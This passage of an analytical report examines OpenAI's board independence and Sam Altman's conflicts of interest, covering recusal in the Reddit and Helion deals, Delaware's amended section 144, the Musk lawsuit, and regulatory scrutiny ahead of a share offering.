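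OpenAI probably met the deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI systems under human control. He announced on 9 September that he was joining the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee (Christiano, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). According to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), OpenAI also said he was joining the Foundation's board. In July, by contrast, OpenAI had announced that Vélez and Vince were joining both boards. Christiano's appointment would satisfy the condition as long as he did not also become a director of the PBC.

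When he joined, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. With his appointment, only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors have no duty to the PBC's shareholders. If he has no seat on the PBC's board, he does not count toward its independent majority.

### Greg Brockman's ties to Altman

People can also lose their independence by depending financially on a colleague. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder and executive, was not on either board in 2026, so his case affects who inside OpenAI could be expected to challenge Altman's deals, not the count of independent directors.

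At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Brockman disclosed stakes in Cerebras and Helion, according to The American Bazaar. Altman had also invested in both. OpenAI had signed a deal to buy computing power from Cerebras. Altman had left Helion's board in March because Helion and OpenAI were looking to work together. He had also given Brockman a percentage of his own family office, the private firm that manages his investments.

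Brockman's share in Altman's family office is more unusual than his stake in Helion, which gives him a reason to favour that one company. Altman gave him the share personally, and it could let him gain from many of Altman's investments. The exchanges' payment limits would not apply to it even if Brockman were an outside director, because they cover payments between companies, not private gifts from a chief executive. A board would have to learn about the gift and judge it for itself.

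At the trial, Musk's lawyers had an email in which Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's family office, described the share as compensation "on the side". Birchall thought it could give Brockman "greater allegiance to Sam". When asked whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that." Birchall worked for Altman's opponent, so his opinion about Brockman's loyalty deserves little weight, but the financial connection still gave Brockman a personal reason to want Altman's investments to succeed.

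## Disclosure, recusal and outside scrutiny

A board can still decide fairly if members with outside interests step aside. The watchdogs found that OpenAI had announced no recusals for its decision on the restructuring. Later testimony showed what Altman meant by recusal in two of his own deals.

### What recusal requires

Full recusal means that the person discloses the interest, stays out of both the negotiation and the vote, and leaves the decision to people without an interest in it. Only abstaining from the vote is not enough, because a negotiator can settle the price and turn away rival suppliers before anyone votes.

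Delaware law asks for less. OpenAI Group PBC is a Delaware corporation, so section 144 of the state's General Corporation Law covers its deals with companies in which its directors or officers have a financial interest. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) rewrote that section. A director or officer now has protection from damages and court orders over such a conflict if the deal meets any one of these conditions:

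- a majority of the disinterested directors approve it in good faith and without gross negligence, knowing the material facts;
- a majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders are in favour, in an informed and uncoerced vote;
- it is fair to the corporation and its stockholders.

Lawyers call this a safe harbour. The interested person can start, negotiate and vote on the deal without losing the protection, but under the first condition the other directors must know about that involvement. If most of the board has an interest, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal. *2025 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law in a Nutshell*, by the law firm Morris Nichols, describes the protection as a shield against liability for breach of the duty of loyalty.

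A director is disinterested if they are not a party to the deal and have no material interest in it or a material relationship with anyone who does. An interest is material if it could reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. Gains that all stockholders share do not count.

Under the safe harbour, people can still sue outsiders who knowingly helped a director breach a duty, according to the law firm Skadden (2025). They can also ask a court to stop a deal that violates the company's agreement with a government authority, which probably includes the conditions OpenAI accepted from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The amendments apply to earlier deals but not to lawsuits already pending on 17 February 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware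 Law* (2025). Musk had sued in 2024, so they did not apply to his case.

### The argument about the restructuring vote

The watchdogs argue that OpenAI's directors have outside interests that gain if OpenAI grows, and that the restructuring lets it grow by bringing in billions of dollars of investment. They conclude that directors with such interests should have stepped aside.

The evidence for the outside interests is good. OpenAI also supported the claim about investment when it told California's attorney general that its old structure was keeping investors away. The link between OpenAI's growth and the directors' gains is weaker. Helion would benefit from a customer with more money to spend, but Taylor's Sierra and D'Angelo's Poe could lose business if a richer OpenAI entered their markets. Taylor and D'Angelo would still have a conflict of interest, though it might not favour the restructuring.

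The conclusion also follows only if these gains were large and direct enough to sway a reasonable director, a premise missing from the watchdogs' summary. OpenAI could object that the gains were too remote. For Altman to profit through Helion, OpenAI would have to restructure, raise money and then sign a contract that made Helion more valuable. The board could address the conflict at that last step by excluding him from the contract decision. A rule requiring recusal by every director whose other investments might benefit from a larger OpenAI might exclude even the owner of a broad technology fund.

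This objection is weaker for an interest that emerged at the 2026 trial. Altman admitted that he had an indirect stake in OpenAI through an investment by Y Combinator, according to Tech Brew. The admission qualifies his 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. The stake also matters for the restructuring, because lifting the profit caps could make an investor's stake more valuable without any further contract. We can't tell whether the gain was material without knowing the size of the stake.

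Delaware's definition fits this interest badly. It excludes gains that all stockholders share because, in an ordinary company, those gains align a director's interests with the owners'. But at OpenAI, returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, so investors stood to gain at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI's 2019 rule, which barred directors with stakes from voting on such conflicts, suited the problem better, though it is unclear whether OpenAI applied it to indirect stakes.

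OpenAI probably had enough disinterested directors to decide without those who had conflicts. Section 144 requires only two on a committee. Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Nicole Seligman had joined the board in March 2024, and Not For Private Gain later listed no commercial ties for either. The directors with conflicts could have answered the others' questions before leaving the room.

Some directors may have recused themselves from the restructuring decision without announcing it. OpenAI does not appear to have published how the directors voted, which of them, if any, stepped aside, or whether a disinterested committee reviewed the plan. When the Tech Oversight Project wrote that directors with potential conflicts were "overseeing the restructuring decision", it was describing the board's membership, not a recorded vote. The attorneys general later reviewed the restructuring and imposed conditions.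 Their review was an outside check on the terms, but it did not reveal who had voted for the plan. The watchdogs' finding is accurate as worded, but it does not establish that any director voted improperly.

### The Reddit deal

OpenAI agreed to a content partnership with Reddit in May 2024. Reuters reported that Altman's Reddit holdings were worth more than $600 million on the day Reddit went public earlier that year. At that value, a 1% rise in Reddit's share price would have added about $6 million to his holdings, roughly 90 times his 2024 OpenAI salary.

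Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the court that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman answered that OpenAI had decided "the board would approve any final terms" and that other people had been in the room with him. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

His answer implies that he was in the room too. This was not full recusal, because he stayed in the negotiation and left only the final approval to others. Colleagues in the room could have objected to a bad offer, but they worked for him. Although the directors could reject the finished deal, they might not have known what terms another negotiator could have obtained. He had also regained his board seat two months earlier, and Reuters' report of his testimony does not make clear whether he left the meeting for the vote.

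The arrangement might still qualify for Delaware's safe harbour, even with Altman present in the negotiation, if the disinterested directors knew about his stake and his part in the talks and approved the terms in good faith. It may therefore be fair to call the arrangement "standard" in the sense of meeting the legal minimum, but "recusal" is a generous term for it because Altman took part in the talks.

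To show self-dealing as well as a conflict, Molo would have needed evidence about the terms, such as what OpenAI paid other websites for similar material.

### Where Altman's recusal from Helion began

Altman testified that he did not sign the 2024 Helion agreement and was "recused from it on both sides", as chief executive of OpenAI and chairman of Helion. But he also testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and that he had vouched for it being a good deal.

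Both statements can be true if Altman stepped aside after making the introduction. However, his recommendation could have influenced the directors and employees who took over, because they knew their chief executive wanted an agreement. Perhaps no one would have considered Helion if he had not suggested it. Something similar happened in 2026, when Altman proposed that OpenAI invest in Helion but took no part in the formal decision, according to Business Today.

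| Deal | Altman's part beforehand | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit partnership, 2024 | Took part in the negotiations | Left to the board, by his account |
| Helion power agreement, 2024 | Suggested working with Helion and vouched for it | Recused on both sides, by his account |
| Helion investment, 2026 | Proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million | Outside the formal decision; OpenAI declined |

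OpenAI declined to invest in Helion despite Altman's support, which is the best evidence that these arrangements can work. But employees had to evaluate a proposal from their own chief executive, and some were uneasy about it. A stricter rule would have required Altman to send Helion's request to a disinterested director and say nothing more about its merits.

### What the board knew about his holdings

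Directors can manage a conflict of interest only if they know about it. Some of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 felt he had disclosed too little about his startups for them to tell how he might gain from OpenAI's deals, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Business Today.

It is less clear how much this contributed to his dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people for a special committee of the new board. In its summary of the review, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, and said that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The published summary does not mention his investments, so it leaves the complaint about his holdings unanswered. The two accounts are compatible, since directors may lose trust in a chief executive who does not tell them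 what he owns.

When the review ended in March 2024, OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, new governance guidelines, a whistleblower hotline and additional board committees. It named only one committee, which was to focus on mission and strategy. The Journal reported that, according to the new board, an audit committee would also check for conflicts among OpenAI's leaders, including Altman.

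OpenAI has never published the details of the policy, and it dropped an earlier promise to show its conflict-of-interest rules to anyone who asked. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the policy bars executives from negotiating with companies they partly own, or whether Altman's part in the Reddit talks complied with it.

Taylor, the board's chair, testified in May 2026 that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies (Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, 2026, *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*). His testimony deserves weight because he was under oath and in a position to receive Altman's disclosures. But he joined the board after Altman's dismissal, so he did not see firsthand what the earlier directors had received. Both accounts would be accurate if Altman began to disclose more after his return.

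### Congress and the state attorneys general

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about an investigation into whether executives use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies they hold stakes in. He asked for a briefing from a senior OpenAI officer on how the audit committee identifies and prevents conflicts. He also requested all documents and communications about that committee since 2015, and every current and past conflict-of-interest policy for directors and officers. The deadline was 22 May.

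These requests were well chosen, because they sought policies and committee records that outsiders lack. The case for the investigation was weaker. Comer relied on press reports, and his main example was the Helion investment that OpenAI had declined to make. He also wrote that the 2023 board had asked Altman to step down because it knew so little about his investments, but this was only one of the directors' concerns. Wegmann and colleagues noted that Comer had supported Musk's work on the Department of Government Efficiency. He was therefore not a neutral party, though that does not make the requests improper.

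Four days after Comer's letter, ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share offerings, to examine OpenAI's filings with special care. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, led the group. The other nine were from Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*.

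State legal leaders were worried about state pension funds. They argued that if OpenAI joined major share indexes, funds that follow those indexes would be "forced buyers" of its stock, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They wanted OpenAI to disclose its conflicts of interest, material relationships and transactions with executives. They also asked for more information about Altman's dismissal.

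The attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing". Helion is a main example in both their letter and Comer's, but it does not prove the accusation, because OpenAI turned the investment down. Their argument about incentives is stronger. They noted that Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, so his finances are only loosely tied to its performance.

Neither effort appears to have produced a public result by December 2026. The House committee does not seem to have released findings or OpenAI's documents, and the SEC, which declined to comment on the letter in May, does not seem to have acted publicly. OpenAI may have answered the committee privately, and SEC staff normally review draft share filings confidentially.

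### Musk v. Altman

Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the restructuring, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Altman testified that he believed he had always acted in the nonprofit's best interest, the Daily Journal reported. Altman's lawyers called the allegations in Molo's cross-examination unsubstantiated.

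On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI had argued that the three-year limit had run out because Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit business dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested in 2023.

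The court therefore did not decide whether Altman's deals were proper or amounted to self-dealing. Even a verdict on the merits might have left that question open, because Musk's case centred on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, not on whether the terms with Reddit or Helion were fair. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but he would have to overcome the ruling on timing before any court could consider his allegations.

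For the watchdogs' findings, the trial's evidence was more useful than its judgment. The trial produced the list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, and Altman gave his account of his recusals under oath.

### What a share offering would disclose

In June 2026, OpenAI filed draft paperwork with the SEC for a share offering, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The draft was confidential, so it gave the public no new information about Altman's interests. That month, OpenAI had not set a date for the offering and was considering waiting until 2027, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to hold out for $1tn*.

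Before it sells shares to the public, OpenAI must publish a registration statement. Under Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, a company must describe transactions above $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer or a close relative of either has a direct or indirect material interest. It must identify the person, the interest and the sums involved, and describe its policy for approving such transactions. The regulation also requires the company to name the directors it considers independent. OpenAI would therefore have to publish much of the information about these interests and transactions that it has so far kept private.

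However, the rule generally does not treat an interest as material if it comes only from a seat on the other company's board or from owning less than 10% of it. Altman's stake of about a third in Helion is well above that limit, but his small holding in Cerebras is not. OpenAI's support for Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup that Altman helped start, might also escape the rule, because Business Today reported that he sits on its board but has no equity.

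Investors would learn more about OpenAI's conflicts if the company listed, but they would also find some board decisions harder to challenge in court. Under the amended section 144, if a listed company's board decides that a director meets the stock exchange's independence test, courts presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which he is not a party. A challenger needs substantial and specific facts to overcome that presumption.

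### The watchdogs' reforms and OpenAI's replies

The watchdogs grouped their proposals in *The OpenAI Files* under responsible governance, ethical leadership and shared benefits. They wanted OpenAI to vet its leaders carefully for integrity and conflicts of interest. In the launch press release, they also called for OpenAI to keep its profit caps, put its mission first and accept strong oversight of its past commitments. OpenAI removed the caps four months later.

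The vetting proposal is sensible but incomplete. The watchdogs' summary does not specify who would do the vetting, what interests would disqualify a leader, or whether OpenAI would publish the results. Vetting at appointment would also miss later conflicts. Taylor launched Sierra after he became chair, and Altman's investments keep changing. Regular disclosure to disinterested directors and a rule against executives negotiating with companies in which they hold large stakes would address these conflicts better.

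OpenAI has not publicly answered the proposal in detail. It declined to comment when the archive appeared, and did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Law about the attorneys general's letter. Its main defence has been the board's confidence in Altman, which the board called "full" after the 2024 review. In April 2026 Taylor called him "uniquely qualified" to lead the company. Neither statement covers what Altman may negotiate on OpenAI's behalf. Taylor's testimony that Altman was open about his outside interests is more relevant, but it covers only disclosure. Altman's account of the Reddit talks shows that he could disclose a stake and still help negotiate the deal.
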